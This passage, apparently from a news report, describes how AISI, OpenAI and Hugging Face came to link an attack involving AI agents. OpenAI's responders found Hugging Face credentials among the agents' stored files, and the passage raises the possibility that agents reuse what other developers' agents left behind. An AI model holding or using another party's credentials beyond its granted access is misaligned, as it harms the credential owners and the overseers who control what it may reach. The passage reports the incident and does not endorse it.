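AISI could connect the two because it ran both developers' models and had transcripts from each. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare records before they realised they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. Developers would have to compare records in the same way to find out whether their agents have been using what other developers' agents left behind.
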